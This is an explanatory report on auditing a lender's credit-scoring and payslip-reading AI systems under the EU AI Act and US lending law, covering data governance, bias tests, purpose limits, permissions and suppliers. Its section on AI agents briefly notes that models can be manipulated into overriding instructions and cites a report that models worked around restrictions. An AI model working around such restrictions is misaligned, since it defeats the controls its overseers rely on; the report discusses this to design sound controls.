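Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models are only beginning to face outside audits of their safety practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels. These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A deployer such as the lender could use the stated level to judge how much weight to put on its supplier's report.

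In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards for the audits are settled.

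## Training data and input data

The lender's scoring model was trained on past loans, so its score for a new applicant depends on which loans were included and how the lender described them. An examiner traces those records from their source to the model, then checks whether current applicants' data resembles them.

The AI Act defines training, validation, testing and input data separately, and Osborne Clarke reproduces the definitions. Engineers use training data to adjust the model's parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that training does not adjust, such as how complex the model may become. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before release. Input data are what the system receives in use, such as a photo of a payslip.

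Data lineage is the record of where data came from and how it was processed. Without it, an examiner may see that the lender's system treats some applicants badly but be unable to find the step that caused it. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, includes in this record each dataset's origin and scope, labelling and cleaning procedures, and version numbers.

### From collection to the live application

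The lender knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its past refusals limit what the model can learn. For each source of records, the lender should have a note of the dates, loan product, branches and original reason for collecting the data. If some records came with another company's loan book, the note should also explain what that company meant by "income", which could be one person's pay or a household's.

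Each past loan then needs a label, usually "repaid" or "defaulted", based on the lender's definition of default. A lender might define default as a payment 90 days late within the first two years. If its staff gave payment holidays to some struggling borrowers and not to others, the labels partly reflect how lenient the staff were. A loan granted three months ago has had little time to default, so labelling it "repaid" would make recent borrowers look safer than they are. An auditor would look for a dated definition of default and the names of anyone who labelled loans by hand.

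Cleaning removes duplicates, corrects obvious mistakes and deals with missing values, but it can also delete a larger share of one group's records than of others'. Suppose an ethnic minority accounts for 8 percent of the lender's loan records, and its members are more likely than other borrowers to have two employers or a short address history, which leaves fields empty. If cleaning deletes 30 percent of their records and 5 percent of everyone else's, their share falls to 6 percent, although nobody decided to exclude them. An examiner could find the cause in a log of record counts before and after each cleaning step.

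Next, the lender splits the records into training, validation and test sets. If one of a borrower's loans is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may do well on the test partly because it was trained on that borrower's data. Engineers who check the test result after every adjustment and keep the version that does best are using their test data as validation data. A test set can also be too small to measure accuracy for a minority group. In a test set of 2,000 loans, a group that accounts for 6 percent of them would have about 120, and if 5 percent of those default, the lender has six defaults from which to judge the model's accuracy for that group. The lender should keep a list of which loans went into which set, the rule for dividing them, and a log of every test run.

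Live inputs may differ from the training data. Clerks typed the lender's old income figures from paper files, whereas a language model reads the new ones from photographs. A clerk might swap two digits, but the language model might mistake the year's total for the month's pay, an error that is absent from the scoring model's training data.

Article 26(4) of the Act requires a deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. This duty makes most sense for the inputs taken together, since a single payslip cannot be representative. The lender doesn't control an applicant's phone camera, but it decides which files the upload page accepts, whether to reject a blurred picture, and what happens to someone whose payslip is in Polish. Rite Aid's staff allegedly ignored its written standard for photographs,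 so an examiner should ask for the rejected uploads as well as the policy. Inputs also change over time, so checking them only at launch is not enough.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 sets the rules for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. It requires data governance that suits the system's intended purpose and lists the subjects that governance must cover. The lender could produce evidence for each subject.

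| Subject in Article 10(2) | Evidence at the lender |
|---|---|
| Design choices | A note on why the model uses income, debts and payment history, and what the lender left out |
| Origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | A list of sources, and a dated memo on why records kept to run loans may also train a model |
| Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | The definition of default, and the cleaning log with its counts |
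| Assumptions about what the data measure | A statement that "90 days late" stands for inability to repay, with known exceptions |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | The number of loans and of defaults, in total and by group |
| Possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Comparisons between groups, the decision that followed, and a repeat test |
| Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | A plan for the missing outcomes of refused applicants |

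The Act singles out biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The lender has this problem, because today's refusals determine who will be in the next training set.

Article 10(3) requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and gaps as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent the intended purpose requires. A lender's model trained on salaried city workers could fall short once the lender starts serving farmers, whose income arrives at harvest, even if every training record is correct. A provider that develops a high-risk system without training a model has to meet these requirements only for its testing data.

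### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare ethnic groups, the lender has to know or estimate who belongs to them. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and several others, and generally forbids using such data unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can compare men with women without an exception.

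Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to permit the processing of special categories of personal data to detect bias. In July 2026, the European Union deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new one also covers deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI. According to Recital 9 of the amending regulation, the permission was extended because deployers and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause bias. It already applies, so that providers can look for bias before their high-risk duties begin.

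The processing must be strictly necessary, and the lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), restrict and document access, and prevent other parties from accessing it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Its records must also explain why it needed sensitive data.

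Two of these conditions complicate an audit. On a strict reading, the ban on access by other parties could stop the lender from giving the data to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write the test and watch the lender's staff run it. Under the deletion rule, the sensitive data may be gone by the time an examiner arrives a year later, so the lender should keep the test program and the totals for each group.

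What counts as "strictly necessary" is also unsettled. Davenport, the convenor of the European working group on this subject, explained in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* why the group had not written a standard for the old Article 10(5). That provision was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and the committee lacked precedents for making phrases like "strictly necessary" testable. Article 4a keeps the phrase. It also doesn't require deployers, or firms whose AI is outside the high-risk list, to look for bias.

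Some companies have tried to avoid the problem by inferring candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or other details in their applications. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described this practice in a November 2024 report on its audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. It found the inferences too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and suppliers had often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. Some tools also let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates.

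The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. Their agreement does not show whether the tools became fairer. In June 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment a priority of its strategy on AI and biometrics. The same month, the Data (Use and Access) Act became law and loosened the UK's limits on fully automated decisions, except for decisions that rely on special categories of data.

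### The unfinished European standards

No harmonised standard yet supports Article 10, and the two standards on data are still drafts. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that both were with the European Commission and would probably go out for public comment in September. Companies can already rely on EN 18286, the standard on quality management, because the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

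The draft on data quality, prEN 18284, contains metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct data is, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias from the algorithm's design as well as from data, as StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* explains. European bodies had already approved a document on data governance and a specification on bias in 2024, but *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a standard.

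In the meantime, companies can measure some aspects of data quality with 18 metrics published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

The bias draft opened for comment in October. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, it would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider would then choose and justify a measure of fairness for each risk and, before running any test, set how much error it will tolerate. It would record these choices in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. An examiner could check the dates, since a tolerance set after the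 test has little value.

Napolitano objects that the provider still makes the choice and that the people affected never see it. The draft also requires testing of data and outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. That gap matters in cases like one she describes from France, where Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 percent of the time and those for mechanics to women 6 percent of the time, although the advertisers had targeted neither sex. A campaign group found the pattern by looking at who saw the advertisements.

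### How an auditor tests the data

Buscemi and colleagues treat data as one of four things to verify, alongside the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. An examiner checking the lender's data can start by tracing 59 randomly chosen training records, each to a loan agreement, a source system, a legal basis and a retention date. As with refusals, finding no failures among the 59 would rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more at 95 percent confidence. The sample should come from the file that trained the live model, because an archived copy may have been tidied.

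The examiner can also have people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. Simple agreement between the two sets can mislead when one label is rare. If 95 percent of loans are "repaid", someone who labels every loan "repaid" without opening a file will agree with the original 95 percent of the time. Auditors therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

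κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Both are 0.95 for the careless labeller, so kappa is zero.

To judge whether the training data is representative, the examiner compares it with current applicants. National census figures are a poor substitute for applicant data, because a lender's applicants may be younger or poorer than the country as a whole. If the minority that lost records in the cleaning step makes up 6 percent of the training data but 15 percent of applicants, it is underrepresented.

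That mismatch is a reason to measure errors separately for the group, but it does not prove that the model is less accurate for them. Six percent of 200,000 loans is 12,000 records, which may be plenty, while 6 percent of 2,000 is only 120. Different approval rates can also produce part of the mismatch without any mistake in the data. If the lender approves 45 percent of the group's applications and 63 percent of the rest, a group that submits 15 percent of applications ends up with about 11 percent of the loans. The cleaning step may explain some of the remaining difference, and so could a recent rise in applications from the group.

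When people reread payslips to check the language model, the examiner should count the errors separately for each group. Suppose that in one day the model misreads 27 payslips from one group's 450 applicants (6 percent) and 33 from the other 2,550 (1.3 percent). The overall error rate of 2 percent would hide this difference. A random sample of 59 from all the payslips would contain only about nine from the group, so the examiner should draw a separate sample of 59 from it. That sample would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one misread payslip.

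Errors in the scores are harder to measure because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The examiner can check whether approved borrowers with the same score default equally often in both groups. A lender might buy data on how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere, or approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and track whether they repay. The second method gives better evidence, but some of those borrowers will default.

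### When the training data are out of reach

The lender bought the language model and cannot see its training data, so none of these tests works on that data. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes 43 automated compliance checks for generative AI, seven of which concern data. It sorts the data into three tiers by who controls it.

The first tier is the foundation model, the general-purpose model that the supplier trained. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the supplier must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Paul and Nandy argue that a company building on the model can rely on this summary and does not have to document a corpus it never had. Their automated check confirms only that the summary exists and is machine-readable, so a pass does not show the lender whether the training data included any Polish payslips.

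The second tier is fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a model to a task. If the lender trained the language model further on 5,000 of its own payslips, it controls those data and should be able to say where each payslip came from, who labelled it and which filters it passed through.

The third tier consists of documents that the system retrieves while answering. The lender might keep a folder of sample payslips from large employers for the language model to consult. For this tier, Paul and Nandy want a log of the text retrieved for each request, a fixed version of the search component, and a code computed from the documents' contents that changes whenever anyone alters them. In their example, the owner of a credit-advice chatbot rebuilds its document index three weeks after the compliance assessment. The chatbot's rate of false answers rises from 4 to 9 percent, but no new assessment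 follows because the model itself has not changed.

The lender can still ask its supplier which languages and document types it tested, what error rates it found, and whether it will use applicants' payslips to train later models. The lender can also test the model directly, without seeing the training data, using Paul and Nandy's method of changing only a demographic detail in a request and looking for differences in the answer. For example, it could produce the same payslip under 100 different names. The correct income is the same on every copy, so any pattern in the errors by name would be evidence of bias.

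### The gap in approvals

Before any review, the software proposes to approve 45 percent of the group's applicants and 63 percent of all others, a ratio of 0.71. On an average day, it proposes to approve about 203 of the group's 450 applicants. At the other applicants' rate, it would propose to approve about 284, or 81 more.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this size. Based on one day's applications alone, the 95 percent range for the ratio is about 0.64 to 0.79. At a small branch, the same ratio would be much weaker evidence of a real difference. If 9 of 20 applicants from the group were approved, the ratio would be 0.71, but two more approvals would raise it to 0.87.

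The ratio alone does not explain the gap. The group may have lower incomes or more debt on average, the scores may be less accurate for them, or the language model may misread their payslips. An examiner could compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories, but if the recorded incomes are wrong, the comparison will miss that error. Correcting all 27 misread payslips would add at most 27 approvals, which would raise the group's approval rate to 51 percent and the ratio to 0.81. That would still leave 54 of the 81-person gap unexplained.

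Equal approval rates are also only one measure of fairness. In Napolitano's illustration, 50 of the 100 candidates wearing blue shoes are qualified, as are 20 of the 100 wearing red shoes. A tool that recommends 80 percent of the qualified candidates in each group, and no one else, selects 40 and 16, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.4. A tool that recommends 30 from each group has a ratio of 1, but at least 10 of its 30 red-shoe candidates are unqualified. When the groups' qualification rates differ, no set of recommendations can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The lender cannot even be certain how many applicants are qualified, because its estimate comes from the repayment records of people it chose to approve.

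### The four-fifths rule and the law on lending

Many lenders would compare 0.71 with 0.8. That threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

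The rule is a screening device for employment and does not determine whether a loan refusal is legal. Its result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approved 99 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the approval ratio of 0.91 would pass, although the second group would be refused ten times as often.

US federal lending law is moving away from such comparisons. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the lender can justify it and no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending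 Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. An assessment of a credit refusal therefore needs to use the version of the regulation in force on the date of the refusal.

Deliberately treating applicants worse because of their ethnicity remains illegal. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included unfair results from an AI underwriting model. A state attorney general may therefore investigate the 0.71 ratio even if an OCC examiner does not.

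The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids indirect discrimination in services offered to the public, but EU law has no four-fifths rule. A lender can defend a practice that disadvantages an ethnic group only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. To show that its cut-off is appropriate and necessary, the lender would need evidence that the scores predict default for this group, but a test set of 2,000 loans contains only about six of the group's defaults.

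## Limits on what the system may be used for and what it may do

Good evidence that the lender's scores predict default among loan applicants would not justify using them for anything else. An examiner therefore looks for a stated purpose, then for the instructions, policies and software settings that should limit the system to that purpose.

### The stated purpose

Credit scoring is a high-risk purpose under the AI Act, but Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that do not materially influence a decision. The lender could hardly rely on that exception, because its score triggers proposed refusals.

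A usable statement of purpose for the lender might be "to estimate the chance that a person who has applied for a personal loan of up to 20,000 euros will default within two years, so that staff can decide on that application". An auditor can check a use of the system against each part of this statement. A purpose such as "supporting credit operations" would rule out almost no uses.

Marketing can undermine a carefully written statement of what a system is for. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm William Fry. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that under the draft, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms and conditions is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's marketing or examples encourage those uses. DLA Piper (2026) expects this to cause problems for many providers of general-purpose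 AI, which advertise their products for recruitment or public-sector decisions. The lender doesn't sell its system, but an examiner can still read its internal presentations. If staff promise the board in a slide that the score will "find us better customers", that suggests a wider purpose than the one in the technical documentation.

### Instructions and policy

Article 13 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use. They must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the conditions that could reduce it, and known circumstances that could lead to harm. Where appropriate, they also cover accuracy for particular groups and the input data the system needs. The lender built its system for its own use, so its instructions are for its own staff.

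The instructions must also deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a provider can foresee that a marketing department may want to see credit scores. Under Article 9, the provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. An examiner should not accept a warning in the manual where a permission setting could have prevented the misuse.

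The deployer then needs its own policy, because Article 26 obliges it to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. The OCC's examiner framework is a practical guide to what the policy could contain. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may call it, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it could take, and what should lead to human review or suspension. For the payslip reader, the lender could specify that only the application software may call it, and that it may open only the uploaded image and return only an income figure.

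### The impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It will therefore apply to the lender from December 2027.

The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It also covers the specific harms those groups could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. At the lender, it might describe daily use on 3,000 loan applications and list applicants with foreign payslips as a group at risk of wrongful refusal.

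The deployer must send the results of its fundamental-rights impact assessment to the authority that enforces the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office, and must update the assessment when any of the details in it change. It can refer to its data-protection impact assessment instead of repeating the text. An auditor can use the fundamental-rights assessment as a description of permitted use. If it names only loan applicants but the logs include people who never applied, either it is out of date or someone has misused the system.

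### Settings that enforce the policy

A policy becomes an enforced limit when the software blocks what the policy forbids. The examiner checks this by trying forbidden actions in a test environment with invented applicants.

| Limit | Setting at the lender | Test |
|---|---|---|
| User role | Reviewers can open scores only for applications assigned to them | Sign in as a marketing employee and request a score |
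| Blocked input | The scoring service rejects requests without an open application number | Send a request with the number of a closed application |
| Restricted output | The payslip reader can return only a monthly income figure | Upload a restaurant menu and inspect the result |
| Amount limit | No one can borrow more than 20,000 euros in 30 days without a manager's approval | Apply for two loans of 12,000 euros as the same person |
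| Approval step | Two managers must approve any change to the cut-off score | Try to change it from one manager's account |

The loan test uses two applications because a limit on each loan would let both through, although together they come to 24,000 euros.

A refusal in the test environment is evidence about the live system only if both have the same settings, so the examiner compares them. The examiner also lists every account that can read scores in the live system, including accounts used by software. Common problems include temporary permissions that nobody removed and former employees who still have access. The lender should be able to produce the request, the reason and the approver's name for each setting changed in the past quarter.

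### What the screen shows

The user interface also limits how people use a score, because most users know only what appears on their screen. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Rite Aid's alerts generally did not include a confidence score.

Suppose the lender proposes to refuse anyone with an estimated chance of default above 10 percent, and the model puts one applicant at 10.4 percent. A screen with a red "REFUSE" label makes this case look the same as one at 40 percent. A better screen would show the estimate, the cut-off and how accurate such estimates have been. If 52 of 500 past borrowers with similar estimates defaulted, the true rate for such borrowers could be from about 8 to 13 percent, so the lender cannot tell from its data whether this applicant belongs above or below the cut-off. The screen could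 also show the payslip beside the income figure and state what income would have changed the proposal.

Labels can discourage misuse as well. If a customer's record contains a field called "credit score", employees in other departments will probably treat it as a general fact about that person. A field called "Default estimate for the application of 12 September" is harder to misread. But someone could still download the whole table and misuse it, so the lender also needs to restrict access.

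To check the interface, the examiner sits at a reviewer's screen with the instructions for use and checks whether each limitation appears where the reviewer would need it. A warning on page 40 of a manual that the model is less accurate for seasonal workers is of little use if the screen doesn't show that the applicant is a seasonal worker.

### The marketing team's list

In September, the lender's marketing team decides to advertise loans only to people who are likely to be approved. Without telling the people who run the scoring system, it obtains a current credit score for each of 40,000 former customers and e-mails those whose scores pass the cut-off.

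An examiner could find this by comparing the number of applications with the number of score requests. At 3,000 applications a day, the lender received 90,000 in September, and each should have produced one request. The access log contains 131,200. Repeated attempts after connection failures account for 1,200 of the extra requests. The other 40,000 came over two nights from a single software account belonging to the marketing database, and none carried an application number.

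The lender's control was well designed, and the scoring service should have rejected those requests. But the record of setting changes shows that on 3 September an administrator exempted the marketing account from the check so that it could produce a monthly report. No approval for the exemption is on file.

The count would have looked normal if the marketing team had copied old scores from a reporting table instead. The examiner should therefore also check who read or exported stored scores, and test the mailing list. If the team had chosen recipients without using the score, about 40 percent of them would probably fall below the cut-off. If none of 59 randomly chosen recipients does, the team almost certainly used the score, or something closely tied to it, to choose who got the e-mail.

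The lender never assessed some of the campaign's effects. If the former customers resemble current applicants, 6,000 of them belong to the ethnic minority whose applications the software proposes to approve 45 percent of the time, against 63 percent for everyone else. About 2,700 of the 6,000 would receive the advertisement, along with 21,420 of the other 34,000. The minority would therefore make up 15 percent of the former customers but 11 percent of the recipients. The six reviewers check proposed refusals, but nobody checks the 15,880 people left off the mailing list, who are unlikely to complain because they don't know about the e-mail.

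The score may also work badly for this purpose. It estimates default among people who applied for a loan and contains no information about whether someone wants one. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. The lender neither considered further analysis of the new use and its limitations nor reviewed whether existing controls could manage the added risk, both of which the guidance describes as sound practice.

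The lender should stop the campaign, preserve the logs and remove the exemption. The examiner then repeats the forbidden request from the marketing account and checks whether any other account has a similar exemption.

### The legal consequences of a new use

The examiner can already object to the campaign under data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids a company to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a law allows it. It also gives everyone the right to object to direct marketing. In the United States, much depends on where the data came from. If the score draws on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally allows a lender to use it to choose whom to approach only if the lender makes those people a firm offer of credit, rather than just sending them an ordinary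 advertisement.

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the campaign would also breach the duty to follow the instructions for use. If the lender responded by adding marketing to the system's intended purpose, that would probably be a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose.

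The lender could argue that it had not changed the system, since the code and the model's parameters are the same. The definition begins with "a change to an AI system" and leaves unclear whether a new use alone is enough. An examiner can avoid this argument by basing the finding on the breach of the instructions. A lender that wants to keep the new use would be safer repeating the assessment.

The lender already has a provider's duties because it built the system. A company that buys an AI system can acquire the same duties under Article 25(1), in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, in any of three ways:

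- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If a small lender buys software that predicts which customers will open an e-mail, then uses the predictions to refuse loans, it has turned a marketing product into a high-risk system and must meet the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The outcome is less certain if a lender uses a bought credit-scoring product for marketing. The rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not high-risk before, so the buyer would become a provider only if the new use counted as a substantial modification.

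When a buyer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for that system. The original provider must still help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. In that case, the small lender would have to document software that it may barely understand.

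### Changes approved in advance

The AI Act allows changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment without a new assessment, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe them in the instructions for use. Otherwise, a lender that retrains its model each quarter would have to either reassess it every time or keep using an outdated model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea furthest. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another submission.

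FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes three parts of a plan for modifying AI-enabled devices. The manufacturer lists the specific modifications it intends to make. It gives a protocol for each one, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together.

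For example, a manufacturer of software that detects instability in intensive-care patients might plan to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The plan could require a new version to detect at least as many real emergencies as the old one on a fixed test set. If a version fails, the manufacturer does not release it. If the retrained model can also predict which patients are ready to go home, the manufacturer cannot add that function under the plan, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

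The lender could borrow this structure. Its plan might allow quarterly retraining with the same inputs and definition of default, as long as accuracy does not fall overall or for any group large enough to measure. The plan should set the test data and thresholds in advance. An auditor would then pick one retraining and compare the dates of the test, the approval and the release. The plan would not cover a new input, such as shopping history, or a new use, such as marketing.

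The comparison is limited because the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the lender assesses its own system and so approves its own plan. A vague plan, such as "we will improve the model as needed", could allow any change, and regulators might not read it until something went wrong.

### Instructions and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools. For example, the lender's agent might request missing documents by opening an application, looking up the customer's record and e-mailing the applicant.

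The lender could instruct the model never to send one customer's data to another. It could also configure the mail server to accept the agent's messages only when they are addressed to the applicant whose file is open. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains the difference. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model ignores or misinterprets the instruction, or if someone manipulates the model into overriding it. The mail server's rule blocks the message whatever the model produces. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its models had in some cases worked around restrictions.

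An instruction is also harder to test than a fixed permission. Even if 299 random test cases produce no violation, the true rate could be just under 1 percent, or almost 30 violations a day across 3,000 daily applications. A fraudster would look for the cases that the examiner did not try. A fixed permission allows or blocks the same request every time, so the examiner can test each route once and repeat the test when the settings change.

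Permissions can still be too broad. The agent's account may need access to every application because the agent could be asked to work on any of them, but while it handles one applicant's case it has no reason to open another's. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid login does not by itself authorise an action. They want software outside the model to decide whether to allow each use of a tool, taking into account who asked for the task and what that person delegated. At the lender, that software would check that the file the agent requests belongs to the application it is working on.

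Some violations arise only from a combination of permitted steps. The agent may read internal fraud notes and may e-mail applicants, but it should not include what it found in the notes in those e-mails. Ordinary access control checks each step separately and would allow both. Kaptein and colleagues propose a check that estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its actions so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The lender could use a simpler version that holds every outgoing message once the agent has opened a fraud note.

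Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with a vendor, Kyvvu. They acknowledge that setting the probabilities correctly is an open problem. Surapani and colleagues list checks at the moment of action and limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps. An examiner therefore shouldn't expect a finished product that solves these problems, and should ask which combinations of actions the lender has considered and how it blocks them.

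Requiring a person to approve every message would add substantially to reviewers' workload. If one application in five lacks a document, the agent would send 600 e-mails a day, and each reviewer would have 100 messages to approve on top of the 200 refusals they already handle. A fixed template sent to the address on file needs little scrutiny, so the lender could require approval only for other messages and give the reviewer a list of the files the agent opened before writing them.

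## Suppliers, infrastructure and security

The lender can set permissions only in software it controls. The language model runs on its supplier's computers, the scoring model runs on rented ones, and part of each applicant's payment history comes from a credit bureau. An examiner therefore lists the parts of the loan system that other companies provide and notes who holds the evidence about each.

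| Part | Who holds the evidence | What the lender can collect itself |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, reached over the internet | The supplier: test results, version history, security records | Error rates on its own payslips; the version that produced each figure |
| Cloud host, which runs the scoring model and stores payslips | The host: building security, staff access, causes of outages | Its own settings, access logs and backups |
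| Bought credit data | The bureau and the firms that report to it | Mismatches with its own loan records; applicants' corrections |
| Software that joins the parts, some of it free public code | Mostly the lender | A list of components and versions; change history; test results |

These parts can depend on one another. If the language model's supplier rents computers from the same cloud host as the lender, one outage could stop both models. The examiner should therefore ask who the supplier's own suppliers are.

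Examiners can easily overlook the software that connects the models. Davis and colleagues take a list of common faults from aerospace, where auditors have checked the connections between components since the 1960s. One is poor sequencing. For example, the lender's scoring model might run before the language model has replied, and treat the missing income as zero. Another is an unexpected input, such as a German payslip showing "2.450,00", which a program might convert to 2.45 euros. In either case, both models could pass their own tests. To find such faults, the examiner has to send payslips through the whole system and check the income that reaches the scoring model.

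### What suppliers owe the lender

Article 25(4) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For the lender, this help could include error rates by type of document and early access to new versions. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

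The requirement does not cover free, open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. So the lender needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain a public code library, and has to rely on its own tests of their code.

Article 53 requires the language model's supplier to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The supplier must also document how it tested the model and the results, but it has to share that file only with the AI Office and national authorities, on request. The lender may therefore receive a general description of the model's limits without the test results behind it. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A lender that downloads an exempt model may get little documentation, but it can keep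 an unchanged copy for as long as it likes.

Article 53 already applies, and the written agreement becomes compulsory for the lender in December 2027. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies that incorporate other firms' AI to review their contracts now.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 covers purchased data and parameter values as well as complete models. Its section on vendors therefore applies to the credit bureau's data, but not to the language model, which is generative. The guidance also recommends documenting and justifying any customisation. If the lender bought a standard credit score and added 20 points for applicants with long employment, an examiner would look for the reason and for evidence that the adjustment improved predictions.

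### The EU's rules on banks' technology suppliers

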